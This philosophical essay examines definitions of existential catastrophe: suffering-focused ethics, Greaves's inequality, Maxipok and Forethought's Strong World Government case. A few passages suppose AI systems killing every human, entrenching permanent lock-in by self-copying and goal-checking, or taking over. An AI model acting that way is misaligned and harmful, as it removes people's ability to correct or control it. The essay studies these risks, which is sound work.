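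The division also does not settle what to do when the fields give conflicting advice, for example when a measure that prevents extinction makes a bad form of society more likely. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies, surveys and a more varied group of researchers to decide democratically which risks are worth taking. They argue that the future belongs to everyone, that diverse groups judge better, and that voters are unlikely to accept extreme sacrifices of living people for a distant utopia.

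On this approach the contented society has a strong claim to be left alone, since its people chose their way of life and each generation chose it again. But a vote can't prove that nothing was lost. Cremer and Kemp's second reason assumes that diverse groups reach the right answer more often, which means they can still be wrong. On Bostrom's reading of "desirable", a society could agree unanimously to stay on Earth and still be making an enormous mistake. On Cotton-Barratt and Ord's reading, where value is whatever "we" care about, the judgement depends on whether "we" means the people of that society or the people alive now, who might have hoped for something else.

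## Futures that contain more suffering than good

Hardly anyone doubts that the members of the contented society have lives worth living, but humanity's actual future might be different. It could include wars, cruelty to animals and tyrannies on many planets, and some people think that even in a mostly happy future, the happiness could not make up for the suffering. If survival is worse than extinction, or only barely better, then extinction is a poor baseline for a definition to measure losses against.

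### Giving suffering more weight

In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) call views "suffering-focused" if they give the highest priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering. Weaker versions count both happiness and suffering but give suffering more weight. Under negative utilitarianism, the strongest version, we should minimise suffering and nothing else matters. Under lexical views, which lie in between, no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of suffering.

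Whether a future is good or bad overall can depend on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. If a future contains 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, measured by intensity and duration, its value is 70 when both count equally, 1 when suffering counts 3.3 times as much, and −20 when it counts four times as much.

One argument for giving suffering extra weight is that it is urgent. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which promotes these views, argues that suffering needs relief, while a neutral absence of happiness does not seem to be a problem for anyone. Another argument appeals to people's preferences. In an informal survey of 99 people, about 45 per cent said they would not endure one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. The sample was small, and the answers may partly reflect fear. Forethought also offers an evolutionary explanation of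 why terrible pain is easier to produce in humans than rapturous joy. An animal can die within minutes, but nothing that happens in minutes can improve its reproductive prospects by a comparable amount. Other beings might be capable of joys as intense as the worst pains, so people's reluctance to accept such trades may reflect the human nervous system more than the relative value of joy and suffering.

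Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out a more formal argument, without endorsing its conclusion. It has two main premises:

- Some number of horribly tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many good lives we add to the world, the result is worse than adding nobody if we also add enough lives that are only just not worth living.

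He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

The first premise implies that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, a million slightly bad ones, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten million billion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the premise. By the second premise, adding a trillion blissful lives along with enough slightly bad ones makes the world worse. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so adding it along with the trillion blissful lives also makes the world worse. The same reasoning works for any number of blissful lives, so if the future will contain even one tortured life, it would be better if nobody were ever born again.

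Denying that all populations are comparable does little to avoid the conclusion. Mogensen shows that some number of tortured lives would still outweigh any number of good ones. If that number is ten billion, it is only one in 10¹⁸ of the 10²⁸ future people in an estimate he cites. Totalists can reject the first premise, since they already think that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. The argument is harder to reject for people who refuse to add up small harms, such as those who would save one life rather than prevent any number of broken fingers, because the first premise is similar to their view.

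The other way to avoid this conclusion is to reject the second premise and hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. Mogensen describes one such theory, lexical total utilitarianism, which scores each life separately for deep goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and for trivial ones. A gain in deep goods outweighs any loss in trivial ones. The choice affects how we judge the present world. In 2007 American farms raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat and slaughtered them at four to eight weeks old. If such lives are slightly bad, and enough of them can outweigh any number of good lives, the world may already be bad on balance.

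### Bliss, pinpricks and extinction

The main reply to these views is that they forbid trades that almost everyone would accept. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, compares two outcomes for the same people. In one, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person has a century of torture, and everyone else has a century of neither pleasure nor pain. If a century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks and there are more than a trillion people, negative utilitarianism favours the torture. Yet everybody, including the worst off, seems better off with the bliss.

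Magnus Vinding argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* that this result doesn't follow from lexical views, on which no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. Gustafsson has another example against these views, which compares two outcomes. In one, everyone has a century of bliss, and then one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. A lexical view with a sharp threshold implies that the second is better.

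Vinding replies that a lexical view need not have a sharp threshold. But if a large enough number of milder pains can outweigh each slightly more severe one, transitivity seems to imply that enough pinpricks can be as bad as torture. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the lexical view has to say that some of the comparisons along the way have no definite answer. Vinding's objection to classical utilitarianism is stronger. That view weighs pleasure and pain equally, and would accept a century of torture for one person if enough other people each gained a tiny pleasure. Gustafsson's examples are good reasons to reject pure negative utilitarianism and sharp thresholds, but they do not count against a moderate view that gives suffering two or three times as much weight as happiness.

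The older objection, which R. N. Smart raised in 1958, is that negative utilitarianism implies that someone who could painlessly kill everyone should do so. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same implication if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. Traditional utilitarianism also implies that it would be right to kill everyone to make room for slightly happier beings. So the objection counts against both theories if it counts against either.

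Ranking one outcome above another does not by itself justify killing to bring it about. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding adds that someone can think happiness never outweighs extreme suffering and still consider murder a great evil. Such a person might also favour survival because they expect humanity to abolish suffering, or because sentient life could evolve again after an extinction and fare worse. Whether extinction is better than survival therefore depends on a forecast as well as a theory of value. A moderate weight on suffering and a gloomy forecast are together enough to bring the expected value of the future close to zero.

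### When survival is barely worth having

Under Greaves's inequality, an event is an existential catastrophe if it reduces expected value by more than a set fraction of the reduction that immediate, painless extinction would cause. The two cases below, which are not from Greaves, apply the inequality to futures that she sets aside when she assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. Extinction is worth 0, as before, and the fraction is 50 per cent unless stated otherwise.

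In case one, humanity has equal chances of a future worth 100 and a future worth −98. The expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 98 = 1. An event then reduces the value of the good future to 98.5. Expected value falls to 0.25, a loss of 75 per cent, so the event is an existential catastrophe. If the good future fell to 98.1, the loss would be 95 per cent, which also passes the 90 per cent threshold. If humanity instead had an 80 per cent chance of the good future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a fall from 100 to 98.5 would reduce expected value by only 1.5 per cent.

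Small changes in probability have the same effect. If the chance of the bad future rises from 50 to 50.3 per cent, expected value falls to about 0.4, a loss of 59 per cent.

A defender of the definition can say that these verdicts are correct, because an existential catastrophe is an event about as bad as extinction, and in case one extinction would lower expected value by only 1 point. But then the term no longer identifies events that deserve special effort. Turning the bad future into a neutral one would gain 49 points, but someone who gave priority to preventing existential catastrophes might instead spend the money on protecting the last 1.5 points of the good future.

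In the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) argues that we may be unable to say whether the long-term future is good or bad in expectation. Well-known estimates of the value of survival assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Yet the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of the political and economic experts he studied declined towards chance within five years. On the strongest version of Kruus's view, we have no more reason to expect a good future than a bad one, so the expected value of survival is zero. Kruus calculates that reducing existential risk would then be less cost-effective than some global health charities. Under Greaves's inequality, any loss would then count as an existential catastrophe, because any positive number is greater than a fraction of zero.

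However, the difficulty of forecasting the future does not show that good and bad futures are equally likely. An observer who can't predict the winner of an election can still predict that the winner will want to stay in office. Forethought expects some future people to try to produce as much good as possible, and far fewer to try to produce as much bad as possible. If so, there is some reason for optimism, at least for someone who weighs good and bad equally.

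When expected value is near zero, even modest uncertainty can change its sign. Suppose one reasonable observer in case one gives the good future a 50 per cent chance and another gives it 49 per cent. For the second observer, expected value is 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 98 = −0.98. The observers hardly disagree about the facts, but under the definition they reach opposite verdicts on extinction.

### When survival is worse than extinction

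In case two, the good future is still worth 100 but the bad one is worth −120, and the two are equally likely, so the expected value is −10. Extinction would raise it to 0, so the loss from extinction is −10, and half of that is −5. Under the inequality, an event is an existential catastrophe if it reduces expected value by more than −5.

An event that changes nothing, such as tying a shoelace, reduces expected value by 0. Because 0 is more than −5, the event would count as an existential catastrophe. So would an event that improved the outlook from −10 to −6, because that reduces expected value by −4. Extinction would not count, because it reduces expected value by −10, which is less than −5.

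Someone with these beliefs should expect the last verdict, but the other two are absurd. Greaves's verbal definition avoids them because it requires a "loss", and tying a shoelace loses nothing. But it also requires the loss to be a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and a fraction of a negative total makes no sense as a measure of how much there was to lose. The definition assumes that humanity's future has a large positive expected value.

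If we ignore the minus sign, the yardstick in case two becomes 10 points and the shoelace no longer qualifies. The problem in case one remains, because the yardstick there is still 1 point. A more thorough repair is to measure every loss against a fixed amount. The table uses 100 points, the distance between extinction and the good future, so an event has to cause a loss of more than 50 points to qualify.

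| Event | Loss in points | Greaves's inequality | Fixed yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case one: good future falls to 98.5 | 0.75 | Catastrophe | No |
| Case one: extinction | 1 | Catastrophe | No |
| Case one: bad future becomes certain | 99 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Case two: nothing changes | 0 | Catastrophe | No |
| Case two: outlook improves to −6 | −4 | Catastrophe | No |
| Case two: extinction | −10 | No | No |
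| Case two: bad future becomes certain | 110 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

The fixed yardstick gives sensible answers in both cases, and it picks out the event that an optimist and a pessimist would both want to prevent. But as our prospects worsen, fewer events can qualify as catastrophes. If humanity has a 40 per cent chance of the good future and will otherwise just fade away, expected value is 40. Extinction would then not be a catastrophe, because it could lower expected value by no more than 40 points.

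The expected-value definition also requires choosing a yardstick for measuring losses. Negative utilitarians can't use the distance between extinction and a good future, because on their view no future is better than extinction. They could instead use the distance between extinction and a specified terrible future, such as a permanent tyranny that tortures its subjects. An optimist and a negative utilitarian could then agree on many catastrophes while measuring them on different scales.

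### Good with a ceiling and bad without a floor

People can conclude that the future has negative expected value without being pessimistic about human nature or denying that happiness has value. Many people have the intuition that a free, peaceful and wonderfully happy society of a hundred billion people would be close to the best possible future, and that making it ten times larger would not make it nearly ten times better. If so, value has an upper limit.

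Forethought argues that badness has no matching limit. In a future it calls Common-sense Infernotopia, all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose we could either let this happen or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts or create the same hell with ten times as many victims. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10 per cent. (The paper reverses this condition, requiring the probability of a painless end to be below 0.1.) If badness levelled off, so that the larger hell was barely 1 per cent worse, we should accept an almost 99 per cent chance of the larger hell for about a 1 per cent chance of a painless end, which seems reckless.

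Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If goodness stops increasing near the level of the happy society while badness keeps growing, the worst achievable future is more than 10²² times as far below zero as the best is above it. If the best is worth 100, the worst is worth less than −10²⁴. A 1 in 10²² chance of somebody filling the reachable universe with suffering is then enough to cancel all the good humanity can hope for. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected value of survival is about −10¹⁵. Forethought concludes that, on this view, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do. It regards this as a problem for anyone who uses an upper limit on value to argue for reducing existential risk.

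Each step can be challenged. Someone who drops the ceiling on how good a future can be can count the bliss of 10²² star systems too, and whether expected value is positive then depends on whether very good futures are likelier than very bad ones. Someone who adds a floor on how bad a future can be has to accept gambles like the one with the larger hell. A third response keeps the ceiling and adds no floor, but ignores extremely small probabilities, as some alternatives to expected value do. This helps only if a universe of suffering is extremely unlikely, and there is no reliable way to tell a chance of 1 in 10²² from one in a million.

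The fixed yardstick also fails under this theory of value. Raising the chance of the worst future by 1 in 10²² would lower expected value by at least 100 points, twice the loss needed to count as an existential catastrophe, and almost any political decision might do that. We could choose a yardstick as large as the worst future, but then the losses from extinction and ordinary tyrannies would be tiny relative to it.

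### A hell that ends

Greaves also uses suffering to justify requiring that the loss of expected value be permanent. In her case of the sadist, Short-lived Astronomical Suffering, more people are tortured in this century than can be expected to live from 2200 onwards, but the victims leave no descendants.

If the future is worth 100 points without the sadist and the torture subtracts 150, its expected value today falls from 100 to −50, a larger loss than extinction would cause.

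This loss is permanent in the sense that, in the year 5000, it will still be true that the sadist destroyed more than the whole value the future had in the 2020s. Greaves excludes this sense in a footnote by looking only at the future from each later date onwards. From 2200, that future is worth 100 with or without the sadist.

Greaves thinks the sadist case is unrealistic, though she does not claim that the victims matter less. She thinks the dangers people actually worry about all reduce welfare across the whole future. A narrower definition directs attention to those dangers but is somewhat less simple. She accepts that narrowing a definition this way relies on one's own beliefs about what is likely and what matters, and that people with other beliefs may find it leaves out important cases.

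Suffering-focused critics have reason to be among them, since on their view the sadist's century could be far worse than extinction, yet the condition excludes it for being short. Anyone who expects computers to run enormous numbers of conscious minds, as Bostrom's larger estimate of future lives supposes, may also find the case less fanciful than Greaves does. Such minds might suffer on a vast scale within a few years and then be switched off. People who worry most about events like these often use a separate term, "s-risks" (risks of astronomical suffering), which covers temporary as well as lasting horrors.

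## A world government that prevents extinction but makes the future slightly worse

Some losses are small but permanent, unlike the sadist's century. Suppose advanced bioweapons could let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to unite under a single strong government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1 per cent to zero. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

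William MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this case Strong World Government in their January 2026 paper for Forethought. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives without the government. Its expected value is then 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it. Forming the government is therefore worse, even though it removes the only extinction risk in the example.

The 5 per cent loss is a trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in how good the future is. Existential catastrophes are very large trajectory changes for the worse, and on the expected-value definition they differ from other such changes only in size. The world government lowers expected value by 4 points out of 99, or about 4 per cent, which is far below the 50 per cent threshold.

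### Dividing an action's effect in two

Forethought splits the effect of any action on expected value into two parts:

change in expected value = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

The action, x, is forming the government. The baseline, b, is what happens if the decision-makers waste the time or money they control, which here means the world stays as it is. Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding an existential catastrophe under each option. Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future under each option, given that no existential catastrophe happens.

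The first product is the action's existential impact, the part of its effect that comes from making a catastrophe more or less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. For the world government, Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 100 and Kx is 95:

- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1 point
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5 points
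- Total: −4 points

Forming the government would be the better choice only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent. But the example counts only this century's risk. If the same 1 per cent risk came back every century and only the government could end it, humanity would have about a 6 per cent chance of going extinct within six centuries without it, so forming the government would be the better choice.

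The formula gives every existential catastrophe a value of zero, because it measures value from the point at which catastrophe is certain. This causes no error in the example, where the only catastrophe is extinction. But suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of the thriving future, a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and a 10 per cent chance of a permanent tyranny that tortures its subjects and is worth −100. An action that made the tyranny less cruel, raising its value to −50, would raise expected value by 5 points. It would change neither P nor K, so the formula would give it no value.

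The 5 per cent figure also depends on a theory of value. Someone who values cultural diversity for its own sake might put the loss at 20 per cent, and someone who values order above all might consider the government an improvement.

### Maxipok

Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule favours the world government, which gives a 100 per cent chance of an OK outcome rather than 99 per cent. In the table, the government makes the future worse by varying amounts, and a loss of more than half of expected value counts as an existential catastrophe.

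| Loss of value under the government | Value of the future with it | Change from 99 | Choice under Maxipok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5 | +0.5 | Form it |
| 5% | 95 | −4 | Form it |
| 49% | 51 | −48 | Form it |
| 51% | 49 | −50 | Refuse |
| 95% | 5 | −94 | Refuse |

Increasing the loss from 49 to 51 per cent makes the outcome only 2 points worse, but it reverses the advice, because the government itself now counts as an existential catastrophe. The formula also wrongly puts the effect of the 51 per cent loss at −99 points instead of −50, because it treats a future worth 49 as worth nothing.

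In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) quotes Bostrom's original description of Maxipok as at best "a prima facie suggestion, rather than a principle of absolute validity". Arepo complains that people have since treated Maxipok much like a principle without any rigorous defence. In the online discussion of the January 2026 paper, one commenter went further and said that a rule of thumb can't be false. We should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules the same people might follow.

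Forethought argues against the more exact claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact. On this claim, for example, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact would also have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact. The commenter, who had once broadly accepted Maxipok, was not sure that they or Bostrom had ever believed anything so strong. To give up the rule, the commenter would have wanted proof that better actions exist and practical guidance on finding them.

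The paper does suggest that governments could delay irreversible decisions, write clauses into major treaties that require later generations to renew them, or temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources in space. They could also make sure that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern advanced AI. But the commenter objected that the paper never shows that people who pursued such projects would do more good than people who followed Maxipok. This seems right, because we are given both the 1 per cent and the 5 per cent in the Strong World Government example, and real governments would know neither figure.

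A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, made the opposite complaint, that Maxipok itself gives little guidance. People who want to reduce the risk from AI disagree about whether to slow its development or to continue and hope to make it safe before someone builds a dangerous version. But anyone trying to improve the trajectory of an AI-driven future faces the same uncertainty.

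### An older dispute

The philosopher Nick Beckstead had already proposed an adjustment to Bostrom's argument in a 2013 essay. Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should take priority because so many future lives are possible. Beckstead replied that the same premise supports improving the general course of civilisation, and that preventing existential catastrophes is only one way to do this. On Bostrom's lower estimate of 10³² future lives, reducing extinction risk by one in a million is worth 10²⁶ lives. If total value is what matters, making the whole future better by one part in a million is worth just as much.

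Bostrom answered that the concept of existential risk is most useful if "likely scenarios fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He agreed that it would be less useful if many equally plausible scenarios differed continuously in how good they were. So the two philosophers agreed about what would follow from each picture of the future but disagreed about which picture is accurate.

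Ord later classified the ways in which people could change humanity's trajectory. He represents the value of civilisation at each time as a curve, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Apart from making an early end less likely, people could change the curve in four ways:

- An advancement makes everything happen a fixed time sooner.
- A speed-up makes history run at a faster rate.
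- A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount.
- An enhancement multiplies the height of the curve by a fixed factor.

The world government is an enhancement in reverse, because it multiplies the height of the curve by 0.95. Its effect can be comparable to that of extinction risk because both are proportional to the whole area under the curve. An advancement of one year, by contrast, adds at most about one year's worth of value at the end of history, and it adds nothing there if the end also comes a year sooner.

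### Whether futures cluster at two points

Forethought calls Bostrom's picture Dichotomy. Its precise form is that the possible values of the future cluster around zero and around some very high figure, with very little probability in between, and that nothing we do can move the future out of these two clusters. Maxipok follows if we can change the chance of ending up in the lower cluster and differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the distance between the clusters. Under Dichotomy, a world government could not make the future 5 per cent worse, unless 5 per cent counted as tiny.

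Bostrom's reason for expecting a cluster at the top was that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". Forethought takes this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value will probably go on to achieve something like 90 per cent, and compares this to a planet's gravity capturing any object that comes close enough. If Bostrom is right, the descendants of the world government's founders would eventually correct its faults, and most of the 5 per cent loss would disappear.

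An immortal dictator is a counterexample. He might never learn what is valuable, or might learn it and not care. If he thought moral arguments might change his mind, he could avoid hearing them. The future could then have almost any value, depending on what he happened to want.

The best argument for convergence relies on economics. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral causes. Each extra dollar she spends on herself adds less than the one before, but each extra dollar she spends on moral causes adds about as much as the one before. For example, let f(x) be the square root of x and g(y) be y/1,000. Once she has spent $250,000 on herself, another dollar adds more to her satisfaction if she gives it to moral causes. With a fortune of a billion dollars, she would give away 99.975 per cent of it, even though she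 cares very little about morality compared with her first few comforts. If future people are rich enough, nearly all the world's resources might go to moral ends.

There are two problems with this. Some selfish desires don't fade in this way, such as the desire to live as long as possible or a collector's desire to own as much of the universe as they can. Moral spending can also be misguided. For example, people with strong ideologies might fill space with temples to their god.

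A commenter on the paper offered an argument that reduces the second problem. People who want to do whatever is right, without being committed to a particular view of it, should come to similar views as they share their evidence, so their futures would resemble one another. But as the commenter acknowledged, the argument doesn't apply to people who care about particular things, such as one person who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows. People who want to do whatever is right could also agree on a mistake, in which case most futures might cluster at a low value.

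Forethought also considers two other arguments for Dichotomy: that value has a low upper limit, and that the best uses of resources are vastly better than other uses. It finds neither sufficient. The next section discusses both.

### Divided resources and divided opinions

Even if some people converge on the best use of resources, others may control most of the resources. Suppose the future would be worth 100 if everyone used their star systems as well as possible, but only one group will do so and the rest will produce almost nothing of value. If that group controls 30 per cent of the star systems, the future is worth about 30. Raising its share to 31 per cent would add 1 point. Removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction would add only 0.3 points, because the future at stake is worth 30.

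One commenter thought that divided resources might support Dichotomy. If thousands of independent groups settled space, their successes and failures would average out. For example, if each of 1,000 equal groups had a 30 per cent chance of using its resources well, the share of all resources used well would nearly always be between 27 and 33 per cent, and the main question would be whether humanity survived long enough to spread out. But this shows only that chance would make little difference. A change that affected every group, such as better laws or moral education before settlement began, could still raise each group's chance to 35 per cent and add 5 points to the expected share.

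Uncertainty gives another reason to doubt Dichotomy. Suppose you have 50 per cent credence in each of two views about how valuable the future will be if humanity survives. On the first, its value will be either 0 or 100. On the second, every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely. You should then think there is about a 50 per cent chance of an intermediate future, so actions that improve intermediate futures matter to you.

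A defender of Dichotomy can answer that the two views may not have equal stakes. If the best futures would be a thousand times better on the dichotomous view, that view should dominate the average. One might argue that the stakes differ because people will fail to converge only if there are no objective moral truths, and less is at stake if there are none. Forethought replies that even if there are such truths, people might ignore them and so fail to converge. A commenter also doubted that less would be at stake if moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, were false. Many philosophers who reject realism still think that we should help the poor, and that this would be so even if we didn't want to.

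Another problem with letting the view with the highest stakes dominate is that it favors increasingly extreme views. A view on which the best futures are a million times better would outweigh the one on which they are a thousand times better, unless we were at least a thousand times less confident in it. A still more extreme view could outweigh that one.

### When a lock-in is itself a catastrophe

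In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter defended a weaker form of Dichotomy. They suggested that most lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects and take us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10 per cent of the value we could otherwise have had. Such a lock-in would itself be an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok would already imply that we should prevent it.

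This allows for exceptions, including Strong World Government, but they may not matter much. Suppose there are ten equally likely bad lock-ins, eight of which would leave us with 5 per cent of the value and two with 60 per cent. The eight severe ones would account for about 90 per cent of the expected loss. Preventing a milder one would be a better use of effort only if it was at least 2.4 times as easy as preventing a severe one. With figures like these, Maxipok would be a good guide to most decisions.

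The commenter's claim is a forecast that depends partly on one's theory of value. On the view that no future can be much better than a happy civilisation on Earth, a mildly authoritarian world government probably keeps most of what matters. Someone who thinks that only a small range of futures comes close to the best will expect most lock-ins to be catastrophes. For the same reason, Arepo objects to applying the term to a low-value civilisation that spreads across the stars. Doing so raises the question of how much welfare a future must lose to qualify, and Arepo would rather ask separately how long civilisation will last and how good it will be.

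### Whether anything short of catastrophe lasts

Maxipok could also be right for a reason unrelated to Dichotomy. Perhaps only an existential catastrophe has lasting effects, and the results of wars, revolutions and even global dictatorships fade over time. Forethought calls this view persistence scepticism and points out that it doesn't quite support Maxipok. If dictatorships fade, only the end of civilisation matters, so people should try to maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. This goal is narrower than avoiding existential catastrophe. It would give little reason to align AI with human values, for example, because an AI that killed every human could carry on such a civilisation.

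Whether Strong World Government is worth forming depends heavily on whether its faults would last. If they have a probability q of lasting for ever and otherwise fade quickly, forming the government changes expected value by 1 − 5q points, so it is worth forming if q is below 20 per cent. Someone can therefore reject the government without being confident that its faults would last, provided that the chance is more than 20 per cent.

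Forethought thinks that a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and describes two ways it could happen. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since it could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check that its goals had not changed. Alternatively, different groups could settle different star systems and keep them. Defenders would have the advantage, because attackers would find it hard to hit specific targets across light-years, and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy what they held. The first division of territory might then last as long as civilisation does.

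Much earlier events could still matter. A dictator who expected to hold power for only ten years might use those years to secure another twenty, and then use advanced AI, if it arrived in that time, to stay in power for good.

One commenter doubted that even an AI with fixed goals would stay the same. New evidence could change what it thought its goals required, or change the meaning of the concepts it used to understand them. It might also have reason to make some choices at random, and an accident could end its rule. These possibilities may be very unlikely in any given century, but there would be a great many centuries. Suppose that the world government had a one-in-a-million chance per century of falling, after which the future would be as good as if it had never existed. Over a billion years, its faults would last for about 100 million years on average, or a tenth of the time. If value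 is spread evenly over the period, the 5-point loss becomes about half a point, and the government is worth forming after all.

### The 2025 debate

In March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, spent a week debating a similar choice. They marked on a scale how strongly they agreed that the next talented person or donation, put to its best use, would do more good by making our extinction less likely than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The second option included only methods other than reducing extinction risk.

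In the debate, "our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI. If AI systems killed every human but went on to live good lives, that would not count as extinction. *Existential Choices Debate Week*, a page of posts from the debate, includes a warning from MacAskill, who took part, that this definition would confuse people. Under the definition, most work on AI safety aims to improve the futures in which "we" survive, though many people think of that work as preventing extinction.

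*Best of* includes an image of the final spread of votes, but the spread is hard to interpret because voters were answering different questions. One voter quoted in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) agreed fairly strongly with the statement but said that he had ignored the definition of "our". Cotton-Barratt disagreed partly because he thought that AI was unlikely to end all intelligent life. Another voter put the chance of total extinction this century at far below 1 per cent. Under the impact formula, even completely successful work to prevent it would then have an existential impact of far less than 1 point out of 100.

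Many who favoured work on extinction thought it was easier. In Tremlett's thread, the commenter Buck wrote that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Another, Nick Laing, challenged the other side to name something done twenty years ago for the sake of the distant future that still mattered. Extinction avoids this problem because its effects certainly last. But failing to think of a past example is weaker evidence if advanced AI is about to make permanent institutions possible for the first time.

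Tremlett also argued from moral uncertainty. Many futures he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would seem bad to him today, so he felt uncomfortable shaping the future beyond making sure it exists. One commenter objected that this reasoning is self-defeating, because if our ideas of a good future are so unreliable, we have less reason to expect the future to be good. Tremlett's other point, that most moral views favour preventing extinction, is less vulnerable to this objection. Governments with very different values could agree to prevent extinction much more easily than they could agree on which values to lock in. Ozzie Gooen had a related worry that if utilitarians captured another 5 per cent of the universe for their own aims, everyone else would have 5 per cent less.

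People on the other side replied that improving the future is neglected. Most people want to avoid extinction, but Derek Shiller argued that few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Someone answered that nearly every political movement is trying to improve the future, and Shiller clarified that he meant navigating a world with advanced AI. A participant in a live discussion during the week tried to measure public demand for survival. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Others doubted that a figure designed for small risks is much help in thinking about extinction.

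Voters also disagreed about whether survival is good. Several expected humanity to create huge numbers of conscious digital minds, and some feared that people would treat these minds as they now treat farm animals. One thought the good and bad possibilities roughly cancelled out, so preventing extinction had close to zero value. But working on the legal status and treatment of digital minds would improve the future in either case, if that work can influence how people treat them. This gives even someone who can't tell whether the future will be better than nothing a reason to do it.

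Robi Rahman argued that we should concentrate on survival now, because new technologies are most dangerous soon after their invention and we will have time to improve the future later. He admitted that values might also need attention now, since the arrival of superintelligent AI could lock them in.

Another participant, jackva, doubted that the question was worth debating, because few projects predictably help with only one of the two aims, and arguing publicly about trade-offs between them could alienate potential allies. Many projects do serve both aims. Preventing an AI takeover, for example, might save humanity and also give it a better future. But if governments ever faced a choice like Strong World Government, they would have to decide whether a lower risk of extinction was worth a less valuable future.

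## A rich and free future that misses most of what was possible

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future, Common-sense Utopia, that they argue could contain only a small fraction of the value humanity could have achieved. Unlike people living under a strong world government, its inhabitants might notice nothing wrong. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They live on Earth or beyond it, choose among many cultures, and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little.

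Unlike the contented society that never leaves Earth, these people have not renounced any technology, so nobody can accuse them of stagnating. Any objection to their future has to be that much better ones were available.

### Value measured by gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure the value of a future, on a scale where near-term extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 100 per cent. They call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 50 per cent. If Common-sense Utopia is worth less than that, a coin toss between the best feasible future and near-term extinction is a better prospect than the certainty of Common-sense Utopia.

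Many people would recoil from that coin toss, and the two philosophers admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. Forethought's January 2026 paper appeals to a more cautious common-sense intuition, that no future is so good that we should give up a guaranteed Common-sense Utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of it and a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction. This shows very little, because someone who thought Common-sense Utopia was worth only 1 per cent as much as that future would refuse the gamble too. To show that Common-sense Utopia is mostly great, we would have to refuse a gamble with odds close to those of the coin toss.

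One reply is that the coin toss could be the better prospect even if choosing it would be wrong, because the choice imposes a terrible risk on other people. This helps someone who objects only to the choice. But if she would also be dismayed to learn that nature had replaced a guaranteed Common-sense Utopia with the coin toss, she already values Common-sense Utopia above 50 per cent, because gambles define value here. Anyone who argues for a lower value has to change her mind about the gamble.

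Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to explain the intuition away. People often think that one more achievement would make their lives nearly perfect, then raise their expectations once they have it. The citizens of Common-sense Utopia might likewise come to see vast room for improvement. But people who always raise their expectations would be dissatisfied even in the best feasible future, so this habit is poor evidence of how much better that future would be than Common-sense Utopia.

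Even if Common-sense Utopia is worth only a hundredth of 1 per cent, its people are as happy as described, and far better off than people now.

### How a single flaw could matter

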